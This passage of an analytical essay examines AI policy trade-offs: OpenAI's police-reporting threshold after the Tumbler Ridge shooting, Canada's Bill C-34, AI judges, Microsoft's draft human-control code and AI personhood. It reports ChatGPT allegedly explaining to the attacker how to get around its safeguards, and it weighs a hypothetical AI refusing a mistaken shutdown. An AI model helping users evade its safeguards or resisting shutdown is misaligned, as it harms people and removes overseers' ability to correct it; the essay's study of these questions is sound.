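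The choice is also not a tragic tradeoff if society can have the cures without the danger. AI systems built for narrow scientific tasks already help researchers design drugs, and if such systems could cure most diseases, few people would die because more general AI was slowed down. Americans who read about Seattle's dialysis committee decided that the country could buy more machines. People who are told they must choose between risking extinction and leaving cancer uncured may likewise ask who limited them to those options.

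## AI decisions that set safety against personal autonomy

Some AI policies would save lives by reducing people's autonomy, meaning their control over their own choices and private communications. For example, a rule could require chatbot companies to report dangerous users to the police. Such policies are hard to classify because people disagree about whether autonomy is sacred.

If a man tells a chatbot that he wants to kill his former boss, the company must decide whether to call the police. Someone who holds both life and private conversation sacred would see a tragic trade-off. Someone who considers privacy a mere convenience would see keeping quiet as a taboo trade-off, because it puts an ordinary good before a life. A third person may hold privacy sacred and suspect that the company reports users only to avoid lawsuits, which would make calling the police the taboo trade-off. Tetlock's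 libertarians, who resented regulation, might take this third view.

When a user is suicidal, the person whose life is at risk is also the one whose choices and privacy are at stake. OpenAI's 2025 policy treated self-harm differently from threats to others. According to Gizmodo, the company trained ChatGPT to direct users who spoke of harming themselves towards help. It sent plans to harm others to human reviewers, who could report an imminent threat to the police.

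### Teen safety, freedom and privacy

In September 2025, the month after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained how the company weighed safety against personal autonomy. He began *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) by admitting that "some of our principles are in conflict".

On privacy, Sam Altman wanted conversations with AI to have the kind of legal protection that conversations between patients and doctors have. But software would still look for serious misuse, and staff might read chats that involved a threat to someone's life. On freedom, he wanted to "treat our adult users like adults". ChatGPT would not normally explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character does so.

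OpenAI put safety first for teenagers. ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with them, even in fiction. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and it would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

To apply these rules, OpenAI needed to know which users were teenagers. It planned to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, treat users as under 18 when it was unsure, and sometimes ask for identification. Altman called this "a privacy compromise for adults" and "a worthy tradeoff".

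This is an unusually open example of tragic framing. Altman named a serious value on each side, said he had consulted experts, and accepted that some people would disagree. If readers accept that framing, his visible struggle should count in his favour, as it did for the hospital director choosing between two boys. But Altman didn't mention OpenAI's commercial interest in keeping people talking to ChatGPT. Readers who think this interest shaped the rules may see a taboo trade-off between safety and profit.

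The statement ranked the values for teenagers but didn't specify how likely or imminent an attack had to be before OpenAI would call the police. Three months earlier, the company had made a decision that depended on that threshold.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself, according to the German broadcaster DW. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 without telling the police.

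OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had not referred the account to police. Software had flagged the account, but staff who reviewed it found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. The chats had described gun violence, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, says that about a dozen employees saw the chats and that some wanted to call the police. It adds that OpenAI later defended its caution by citing the "distress" that unannounced police visits could cause young people.

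The Standard quotes the threshold as a "credible or imminent plan". A detailed plan for an attack in six months might be credible without being imminent, so it would meet this threshold but not one that required the plan to be both credible and imminent.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives and were disappointed by what they heard. The justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the shooter's account to the police. Its looser criteria could allow a referral even if the user hadn't mentioned a target, a method and a time.

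The outcry can't fully explain the change, because O'Leary said the new criteria dated from several months earlier. But OpenAI evidently hadn't used them to reconsider this account. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in March the AI minister asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI also didn't find a second account until after the attacker's name became public.

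Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In September the province sued OpenAI in California. Its lawsuit is one of several that may depend on the company's internal records. That month, a journalist revealed some of the attacker's chats and reported that ChatGPT had explained to the attacker how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

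Critics treated the employees' debate as proof that OpenAI had seen the danger, and the debate earned the company little credit for taking the decision seriously. As with the carmaker in Viscusi's experiment, it is hard to separate anger at weighing lives from anger at knowing about a risk and doing too little.

### The arithmetic of one telephone call

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). If the choice was between eight lives and a phone call, almost nobody would defend OpenAI's decision. But in June the company couldn't know which of its worrying users would kill someone in February. It needed a rule for when to call the police, and any rule that led it to report this user would have led it to report other people too.

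An example with invented numbers shows how many innocent users a company might report for each life it saves. Suppose that in 10 of every million conversations, each with a different user, the user will go on to try to kill one person. The software flags 9 of these 10 users, but it also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest, or about 1,000 people. Fewer than 1% of the flagged users are dangerous. If the company reports everyone flagged, and police visits save a life in three of the nine dangerous cases, it reports about 333 innocent users for each life saved.

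In general,

innocent users reported per life saved = (1 − p) × f ÷ (p × d × r)

where p is the share of users who are dangerous, f is the share of innocent users reported, d is the share of dangerous users reported and r is the chance that reporting a dangerous user saves a life. The rarity of the danger matters enormously. If one user in 10 million were dangerous instead of one in 100,000, the 333 would become about 33,000.

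Human reviewers can dismiss many false alarms, but they will also dismiss some real ones. Here is how two thresholds might compare with reporting every flag:

| Rule for calling the police | Dangerous users reported | Innocent users reported | Lives saved | Innocent users per life saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict threshold | 4 | 20 | 1.3 | 15 |
| Loose threshold | 8 | 400 | 2.7 | 150 |
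| Every flag | 9 | 1,000 | 3 | 333 |

The averages in the last column understate how many more innocent people are reported for each additional life saved when the rule is loosened. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one saves another 1.3 lives but results in reports of another 380 innocent people, or 285 for each additional life. Moving from the loose threshold to reporting every flag results in reports of another 1,800 innocent people for each additional life.

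Whether 285 mistaken reports are too many depends on how much each one harms an innocent person. At $14.2 million per statistical life, the looser threshold would be worthwhile if each mistaken report did less than about $50,000 of harm ($14.2 million ÷ 285). Most police visits probably do much less than that. But many people would find this calculation offensive, and it leaves out the users who stop confiding in the chatbot.

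Some of those users may be suicidal, so a company that counts only the attacks its rule prevents may overlook deaths that the rule causes. Suppose that in the same million conversations, the chatbot steers five suicidal people to help that saves them. If fear of the police drove away a quarter of them, 1.25 people would die, which nearly cancels the benefit of the looser threshold. Nobody knows the true figures, and the Raine lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT made a suicidal boy's situation worse.

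This problem is less acute for reports of child sexual abuse, because they often concern images that are already illegal, so no one has to predict a crime. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026.

### What people want companies to report

A month after the shooting, the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 Canadians whether the law should make AI companies report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics (*Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents*, 2026). Only 9% said no, while 45% wanted companies to report only illegal activity and 32% wanted them to report potentially illegal activity as well.

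The institute states in its heading that three-quarters of Canadians want companies to report users who break the law. That is accurate but may mislead readers about Tumbler Ridge, because describing gun violence to a chatbot is not necessarily a crime. The most popular answer therefore might not have required OpenAI to report the account. Opinion also varied by age and sex, with 17% of men under 35 wanting companies to report potentially illegal activity, compared with 46% of women aged 55 or over.

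*Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy, 2026) found that 79% of 1,454 Canadians surveyed were concerned about chatbots violating privacy and 78% about chatbots damaging mental health. Someone can hold both concerns without having decided whether privacy or safety should take priority.

People also support restrictions more readily when a question leaves out their drawbacks. Angus Reid found that 75% of Canadians favoured banning under-16s from social media, but the question didn't mention that adults might have to prove their age. Even among supporters of the ban, 70% thought that parents, not governments, should be mainly responsible for teenagers' use of social media. Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids* reports 69% support for age restrictions on chatbots.

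A better survey would give people the numbers. It could describe a rule that saves one life and vary how many innocent users it sends the police to (15, 150 or 1,500). If support hardly fell as the number rose, participants would be as insensitive to quantity as those in the early studies of protected values. The survey could also tell half of the participants that the police do the monitoring and the other half that a company does, to test whether people object more to surveillance by the state.

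### Canada's bill

Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2026, requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill, and to direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. In *Everything All At Once* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, calls this the direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge. The bill does not require chatbot companies to report users to the police, but they must disclose any criteria they use for notifying the police and how often they do so. A review after five years will consider whether to make reporting compulsory.

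The duty to interrupt makes false alarms much less harmful. A novelist whose murder scene triggers the software loses a few minutes and doesn't have to explain herself to an officer. But someone set on killing can ignore the crisis line, and nobody else will know.

Child-safety advocates want Parliament to act quickly. In The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026), a paediatrician and other experts urge members of Parliament to pass the bill. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, had already urged ministers to act immediately. The argument for protecting children first is strong. A 13-year-old may not understand the chatbot risks that adults can choose to take, and a child who dies loses every later choice. Without a law, companies also privately set the rules for protecting children, and the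 public may learn those rules only after someone dies.

Civil libertarians worry that monitoring could keep expanding. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that almost everything people write now passes through a technology company, so a duty to report chats could spread to emails and stored documents. He warns that if the standard for reporting is too low, innocent users could face police investigations "or worse". He also opposes the bill's provisions for keeping under-16s off social media. He told a parliamentary committee that tens of millions of people might have to prove their age, and that face scans cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*).

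Bill C-34 could increase reports to the police even without a duty to report. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that vague duties and large penalties may push companies to send the police false alarms. The police could then see private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. The largest administrative penalty is the greater of $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue.

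The two camps agree on some points. Geist supports a legal duty to protect children through better design and considers the bill's main duties for chatbots reasonable. The camps mainly disagree about who should lose some privacy, and how much, to make children safer.

Canadian law weighs privacy against the state's interest. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that a search must strike an appropriate balance between the two and go no further than reasonably necessary. Governments are also taking more interest in chatbots. OpenAI reported that government requests for the content of users' data rose from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026. These figures exclude reports the company made on its own initiative.

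### Visible victims and unseen intrusions

Research on taboo trade-offs predicts outrage when a company's caution seems to have led to the deaths of identifiable people. It predicts much less outrage when software scans millions of private chats, because no particular person seems to suffer. The first prediction fits the reaction to Tumbler Ridge, which included ministerial summonses, an apology and a lawsuit. The anger returned when the chats became public seven months later.

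The second prediction was less accurate. Geist (2026) recalls that an earlier Canadian plan for online safety was widely criticised because it encouraged platforms to monitor users and report them rapidly to the police. The government had to start again, even though critics had no victim comparable to a murdered child. It still did not make reporting compulsory in June 2026, only four months after the shooting. Organised critics can apparently make up for the lack of an identifiable victim, at least when the government has to publish its plan, but a company that changes its own threshold doesn't face the same public debate.

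*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) bars social media companies from publishing the circumstances in which they notified the police. This protects investigations but makes it harder for outsiders to find out how many reports intruded on harmless people.

As of early December 2026, the committee was still holding hearings on the bill. A mistaken report could change the debate. If a chatbot company sent police to a house and they shot an innocent teenager, monitoring would also have an identifiable victim with a grieving family, and people might demand to know why the company had called.

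## AI decisions about human status

If a chatbot company reports a user to the police, the user might accept the loss of privacy but still resent that software made the first judgement. People who object to AI in this way often conflate three claims: that only people should make certain judgements about other people, that humans should keep final control over AI, and that humans rank above machines.

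Someone can hold any one of these views without the others. If a country let software try criminal cases but could switch it off at any time, humans would keep final control, but defendants would lose their human judges. A woman who thinks a machine with feelings would matter as much as a person may still want a human to decide whether she goes to prison. An investor who thinks of a trading program as a mere tool may let it trade without supervision.

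### Machines that judge character

AI can already search a person's posts for signs of aggression or sexism, and a company could turn these signs into a score for an employer or a dating site. *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2022) reports a survey of a representative sample of 446 British people. About 40% found it unacceptable for machines to measure moral traits, and 26% found it acceptable. People who expected the measurements to be good were more willing to accept them, which suggests that much of the objection comes from doubts about how well the machines would perform.

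Better measurements may not stop people from expecting AI to misjudge them, because people tend to overestimate how unusual their moral profile is. Purcell and Bonnefon defined 16 moral profiles by whether a person scores high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. They worked out how common each profile was from 131,015 people's answers to an online questionnaire. About 500 Americans then saw the 16 frequencies as unlabelled bars and guessed which bar was theirs. Of these, 88% thought their profile was rarer than it was, and a second group made the same mistake when offered money for a correct guess. In a further study, participants expected AI to do worse with unusual profiles, and those who expected this most strongly also tended to expect worse scores for themselves.

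The 88% probably overstates the bias. Common profiles contain more people, so even random guesses would pick a rarer profile more often than a more common one. But if the bias is real, an objection based on performance can last almost as long as one based on principle.

### Machines that convict

Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, asked 793 Swiss students about an AI that decides, with no human involved, whether to convict someone of a minor assault. The descriptions of the AI varied in whether it always reached the same verdict on the same facts and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim.

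Students rated the use of the AI from 1 to 5. Consistency raised the rating by 0.26 points and empathy by 0.45. For a woman studying humanities or social science in Zurich, Schenk's estimates imply a rating of about 2.5 for an AI with neither quality and 3.2 for one with both, just above the neutral midpoint. Empathy mattered nearly twice as much to students who valued their relations with other people highly as to those who valued them little.

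This is a problem for people who promote AI judges as impartial, because the students cared more about empathy, which present systems are widely thought to lack. But most students rated all four versions, which may have drawn their attention to the differences. An AI that truly empathised would also be so much like a person that accepting it is weak evidence of willingness to accept a machine.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked about human judges, which Schenk did not, and found that Americans considered a hearing before a human judge fairer than one before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons that people could follow. It also seemed to depend more on doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than on doubts about whether the parties could have their say. Judges were among the workers Friis and Riley's respondents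 least wanted to replace, but these findings suggest that evidence may overcome much of that reluctance.

### The right to a human decision

European law protects human judgement more firmly than these answers suggest, but not absolutely. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Examples include refusing a loan or rejecting a job application.

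The rule has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. A German credit agency argued that the rule didn't cover it because it only calculated scores and banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily.

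People can waive their right to a human decision to get a faster loan, so the law hardly treats that right as sacred. It comes closer to treating human judgement as sacred in court. A French law of 1978 barred judges from basing a verdict about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality, with no exception for defendants who consented. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 states that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision.

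Britain kept the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions when it left the EU, but loosened them in 2025. Organisations may now leave most significant decisions to software if people can ask for a human to review the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, keep stricter protection. Digital-rights groups objected to the loosening. Parliament passed it as part of a long bill on data use, which made giving up some human judgement look like a routine trade-off.

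### A court AI that is fairer than judges

The closest thing to evidence that a court AI could be fairer than human judges comes from bail decisions, in which American judges choose who waits for trial in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on hundreds of thousands of New York City cases. In simulations, it could cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing missed dates. It could do so while also reducing racial disparities among those jailed.

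Those were simulations, and proving that a machine is fairer is harder than it sounds. Consider a program that marks defendants as likely to reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Marked high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Marked high-risk and would reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Marked high-risk but would not reoffend | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, 80% of the people the program marks high-risk would reoffend, so the mark indicates the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. But among those who would not reoffend, the program wrongly marks 10 of 50 in group A (20%) and only 4 of 80 in group B (5%). When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can equalize both percentages across groups while also catching the same share of reoffenders in each. People therefore have to decide which kind of fairness matters before they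 can call the program fairer.

Assume, though, that the AI beats human judges on every measure that people care about. The case for keeping the judges then rests on dignity, and its usual form has five steps:

1. A criminal conviction publicly blames a person as well as punishing them.
2. Only someone who can understand why the accused acted, and who can be held to account for the verdict, is in a position to blame them.
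3. A machine can't do either of these things.
4. A machine that convicts someone therefore treats them as an object to be sorted.
5. This wrong is worse than the extra mistakes that human judges would make.

The claim about blame is plausible for a murder trial but much less so for a parking fine. It hardly applies to bail, where the court predicts what a defendant will do and isn't supposed to blame them yet. Under the same argument, a machine could acquit, because acquitting someone doesn't involve blame. A victim might still feel slighted if a program dismissed their complaint.

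Many human judges don't meet the requirement that a judge understand the accused. A magistrate who hears dozens of cases in a morning may give each defendant a few minutes and little thought. Defenders of the requirement can reply that a careless magistrate fails in a duty that a machine cannot have, and that an appeal court can reprimand the magistrate. But people also write the laws and approve the programs, so a minister could be held responsible for an AI's verdicts, though less directly.

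The last step is the weakest. Suppose human judges convict 50 of every 1,000 innocent defendants and the AI would convict 30. Keeping the judges gives all 1,000 people a human decision, but 20 more of them are convicted of something they didn't do. If a judge wrongly convicts a man after disbelieving him because of his accent, the judge has insulted his dignity as well as made a mistake. It would be odd to claim that the court respected him because a human made the decision.

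Choosing between human judges and an AI court is a tragic trade-off because dignity is at stake on both sides. The concept of a sacred value doesn't settle the choice, since someone could prefer the judges because they hold human judgement sacred, or the AI because they hold innocence or racial equality sacred. As with autonomous weapons, the trade-off becomes taboo if the government's real aim is to save money. Supporters of an AI court would therefore be wise to show that it convicts fewer innocent people before they mention what it costs.

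A court could also avoid part of the conflict by letting defendants choose the AI, much as many American defendants may give up a jury. Or the AI could check each conviction by a human judge and order a new hearing when it found a likely error. That would keep humans responsible for convictions and still catch some of the 20 mistakes. It would cost more than using either judges or AI alone, so a government's willingness to pay for it would show how much it values dignity and accuracy.

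### What human control would cost

A person can accept an AI court and still insist that humans be able to overrule AI or shut it down. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) compares the draft to a constitution. THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that it ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

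Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the code also forbids models to resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, or to expand the goals they receive. Any AI system to which a model delegates work must obey shutdown orders too. Neither customers nor users can switch off the code's red lines.

Under the draft, human control is sacred to the extent that an AI should preserve it even when this has bad consequences. For example, an AI repairing a hospital's booking system overnight may find that it needs a database nobody has allowed it to open. It should stop and leave the system broken until somebody gives permission, even though patients may miss appointments and the hospital may prefer a rival's AI that would have finished the job.

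The harder case is when human control leads to deaths. Suppose an AI is directing ambulances and an authorised technician shuts it down by mistake. If the AI obeys, someone may die waiting. The best argument for obeying is that an AI able to refuse mistaken orders could also refuse correct ones, which would lead to more deaths in the long run. This is a good argument, but it supports human control as a way to prevent harm, so it would weaken if AI became reliably better than people at telling good orders from bad ones. Someone who holds human control sacred would want the AI to obey even then.

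The draft code places the sacrifice on the models and their users, so it doesn't show what Microsoft would give up. Gibson reports that the company puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence, which would be a large sacrifice if rivals built such a system first. But in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI says it wants to keep humanity in control and to speed up work on the world's most pressing problems, as though it will not have to choose between them. The code was open to public comment for six weeks, and Microsoft intends to use a revised version only from 2027, so it could still soften the rules before it has to give anything up.

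Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has used more absolute language. On 30 November 2026 he called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he fears that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction. He wants countries to agree on four guardrails during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

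- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails require less than the principle does. People could satisfy them while AI did nearly all the work of building its successor, as long as someone could notice a problem and intervene. If "always retain control" means that a person must understand and approve each change, AI research could go no faster than people can review the changes. Burnham didn't say whether he would accept that delay, or what Britain would do if another country refused to sign. He also promised better health care, good jobs and economic growth from AI, and strict control might delay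 all of these.

The government has set aside another £500 million for purposes that include testing advanced AI and defending against cyberattacks. But money is the easiest thing to give up for a sacred value, and few voters will complain about spending it on safety. Nobody can tell how firmly Burnham holds the principle until it conflicts with something else he wants, and the same is true of the workplace-safety spokesman's promise never to put a price tag on life. The loosened rule on automated decisions doesn't contradict the principle, because a government can keep control of AI as a whole while letting software decide individual cases.

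### What people think they owe machines

Many people believe that humans matter more than machines. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey cited by Eriksson and colleagues, 71% of Americans agreed that sentient AIs (those that can feel) would deserve respect, yet 85% thought that AIs should remain subservient to humans. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025) that in 2023, 38% of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported banning its development.

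In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 Americans who should count as a legal person or be able to bring a lawsuit. Only about a third would ever allow this for a sentient AI, fewer than for animals, the environment, companies or people not yet born.

Eriksson and colleagues asked about particular ways of treating AI. A rating of 4 is neutral:

| Treatment | Acceptability, from 1 to 7 | Share who called it risky |
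| --- | --- | --- |
| Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy | 6.01 | 0% |
| Shutting down an organisation's AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing | 5.24 | 29% |
| Deleting a personal AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 | 15% |
| Treating an AI with human-like intelligence as property to discard at will | 3.65 | 28% |
| Being consistently rude to a voice assistant | 2.82 | 20% |
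| Forcing an AI to work beyond its safety limits | 1.61 | 93% |

Eriksson and colleagues see a paradox in people who thank an AI but would end its existence against its wishes. These responses may be consistent, because the AI in the question only claims to be conscious. A respondent who thinks the claim is false has no reason to keep the program running for its own sake. People may also thank a machine out of habit, or because they don't want to become rude. The low rating for breaking safety limits probably reflects the danger to humans. To learn whether people would shut down a conscious AI, researchers would have to convince them that the AI was conscious.

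Such beliefs vary with temperament. Pauketat and Anthis surveyed 300 Americans for *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (2022). Those who gave AI more moral weight tended to be science-fiction fans, feel warmly towards AI and believe that objects can have a kind of spirit. Those who looked down on AI because it isn't made of living matter gave it less. Participants also attributed more capacity for emotion to future AIs than to present ones, so some who now deny machines any moral weight may not intend to do so forever.

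### Laws against AI personhood

Some American legislators want to rule out legal personhood for AI in advance. At least three states already deny it: Idaho since 2022, North Dakota since 2023 and Utah since 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 proposed to declare AI systems non-sentient and to forbid them to marry, own property or run a company. It would also have made the people behind an AI responsible for any harm it caused.

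These laws are weaker evidence of a sacred value than they seem. Utah's law covers bodies of water, plants, animals, the weather and astronomical objects as well as AI, so it was probably a response to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals as much as to fear of machines. All three states also treat companies as legal persons, though nobody thinks companies have feelings, because legal personhood is partly a practical tool that lets an organisation sign contracts and be held responsible for its debts. Legislators can deny it to AI simply to stop developers from blaming their own programs for accidents. Few people now think AI deserves rights it lacks, so denying it personhood requires no sacrifice from voters.

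Microsoft ranks humans above machines more directly. Gibson says the core philosophy of its draft code is that people matter more than AI. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that the company wants to keep people "at the top of the food chain". In the LessWrong forum post *towards humanist superintelligence*, a critic accepts that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, seems sincere, but fears he will conclude that nobody need worry at all about how people treat digital minds. That conclusion wouldn't follow from ranking humans first, since most people who rank humans above dogs still think it wrong to torture a dog.

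Suleyman would prefer that society never face the question of how much a machine's feelings count. According to eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’*, he warns that a company can train a model to talk about satisfaction or discomfort it doesn't feel, and that such talk may shape how people see the model. The public's support for banning sentient AI fits the same strategy, because a society that never builds a machine with feelings avoids the question.

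The strategy may fail if nobody can tell whether a machine feels anything. People are comfortable with human control partly because most of them assume that shutting down an AI harms nobody. If they came to believe that an AI could suffer or want to live, some would see each shutdown as a tragic trade-off between human safety and the interests of another being. Others would give human life infinite weight against any machine's, and might find even the question insulting.

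## Handing tragic choices to machines

Jurors disband without explaining their verdict, and a fair lottery chooses at random, so both let a society make a tragic choice without any official having to say whose life counts for less. An algorithm might offer the same relief. If a program picks which patient gets the last intensive-care bed, the program feels no guilt, and the doctor can say that she didn't choose.

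An algorithm is only partly like a lottery, because it ranks people by criteria that somebody chose or that it learned from data. The officials who drew birthdays for the 1969 draft weren't comparing the men they sent to war. A program that learns its own criteria is closer to a jury, since even its designers may be unable to say why it ranked one patient above another. The national kidney formula resembles neither, because anyone can read its rules.

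### Danaher's argument

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", which arises when a machine that learns from experience causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame. Philosophers still dispute whether such gaps exist. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, those who believe in them think responsibility depends on facts such as control and knowledge, while some who deny them think it depends on whom a community can fittingly hold responsible.

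In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), the legal scholar John Danaher disputes the majority view in this debate that a responsibility gap would be bad. His first premise is that moral life is full of tragic choices, conflicts in which honouring one obligation leaves another unmet. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone who thinks they married on a Friday, then learns it was a Saturday, drops the mistaken belief. But someone who spends the summer in Aruba instead of New York may still wish they had seen New York. Moral conflicts are like the second case, so a doctor who can save only one of two patients still feels that she owed something to the other.

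Danaher's second premise is that people cope with such choices in three ways, all of them flawed:

| Way of coping | Advantage | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illusion: people persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic | They avoid guilt and can get on with things | The belief is false and may collapse |
| Delegation: they pass the choice to somebody else, or toss a coin | The burden moves to someone better able to bear it | A few people may bear too much, and the rest get out of practice at moral judgement |
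| Taking responsibility: they choose and live with the result | They face the truth and develop their judgement | Others may punish them unfairly for a choice that had no good answer |

The third premise is that delegating tragic choices to machines does less harm than delegating them to people. Facebook's content moderators spare others from seeing violent and abusive posts, but the work badly harms their mental health. Software could make the same decisions without suffering. But Danaher thinks people get the full benefit only if they stop looking for a human to hold responsible, because otherwise the guilt and blame return to whoever used the machine. He concludes that some responsibility gaps are welcome, but only for tragic choices and reliable systems. He would not extend the argument to any machine that could feel distress.

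Rebecca Crootof, reviewing the paper for Jotwell, suggests that similar arguments apply to drone operators and to people who review police body-camera footage. These are good reasons to use machines, but they don't depend on a responsibility gap. Much of the harm to moderators comes from looking at the material, and software would spare them that even if Facebook's executives remained fully responsible for its rules. Danaher's argument better fits the doctor with two patients, because the choice itself causes the doctor pain.

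### People still choose

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that anyone can delegate responsibility to a machine. In an example that Danaher adapts from him, hospital managers let a program divide their budget between treatments, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, so it is hard to see why using a program should excuse them.

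Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the result is not. Two farmers who argue over a field may be right to call in an arbitrator, and they don't become responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. This works for arbitrators because they form their own view of what is fair. A program's designers settle much of that in advance, when they choose its goal and its data. Amazon, for example, trained a program to screen job applicants using data from its own past hiring, which had favoured men. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that people had made biased decisions about individual applicants before, and now made a design decision that introduced the same bias. (Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never really used it.)

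Another objection is that people who lose out are owed an explanation. Danaher suggests that insurance funds could compensate people harmed by a machine without their having to find a culprit, but compensation wouldn't explain the decision. A hospital can excuse its doctors and still tell a widow how it ranked her husband. If his file contained the wrong age, she couldn't find that out without the explanation. When a government makes the decision, American law treats explanation as a core part of due process, partly because officials may otherwise put their own interests ahead of the public's.

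Delegation can also hide the values built into a system. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that algorithms instead expose those values, because programmers must spell out compromises that a human judge could leave vague. If so, using a machine makes a tragic choice harder to ignore. Danaher accepts that this can happen, but answers that designers can also build opaque systems, and that opacity is sometimes desirable.

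This is the weakest part of Danaher's case, because the people who would choose an opaque system have their own reasons to want one. As *Algorithmic Opacity* notes, disclosure exposes decision-makers to lawsuits and bad publicity, while most of its benefits go to the public. Danaher cites Facebook, which denied responsibility for anti-Semitic advertising on its site by pointing to the complexity of its algorithms, although it controlled them and earned money from the advertisements. To prevent such evasion, he wants an open debate before anyone delegates a tragic choice. People might well agree to trust a system they can't inspect, much as they trust juries, but they would then struggle to tell whether it treated some of them worse than others.

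If the aim is only to spare people from choosing, a lottery does that without hidden values. Danaher's best reply is that people often want somebody to weigh reasons, as when a government divides money between hospitals. But if a program does the weighing, people can ask who decided how much each reason counts.

### Passing the blame

Experiments can test whether machines relieve anyone of blame in practice. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, first showed how well letting another person decide shifts blame. They put Swiss students in groups of four to share 20 points, worth about $2.40 each. Player A could give everyone 5 points, give himself and player B 9 each and the other two 1 each, or let B decide. One of the two receivers could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

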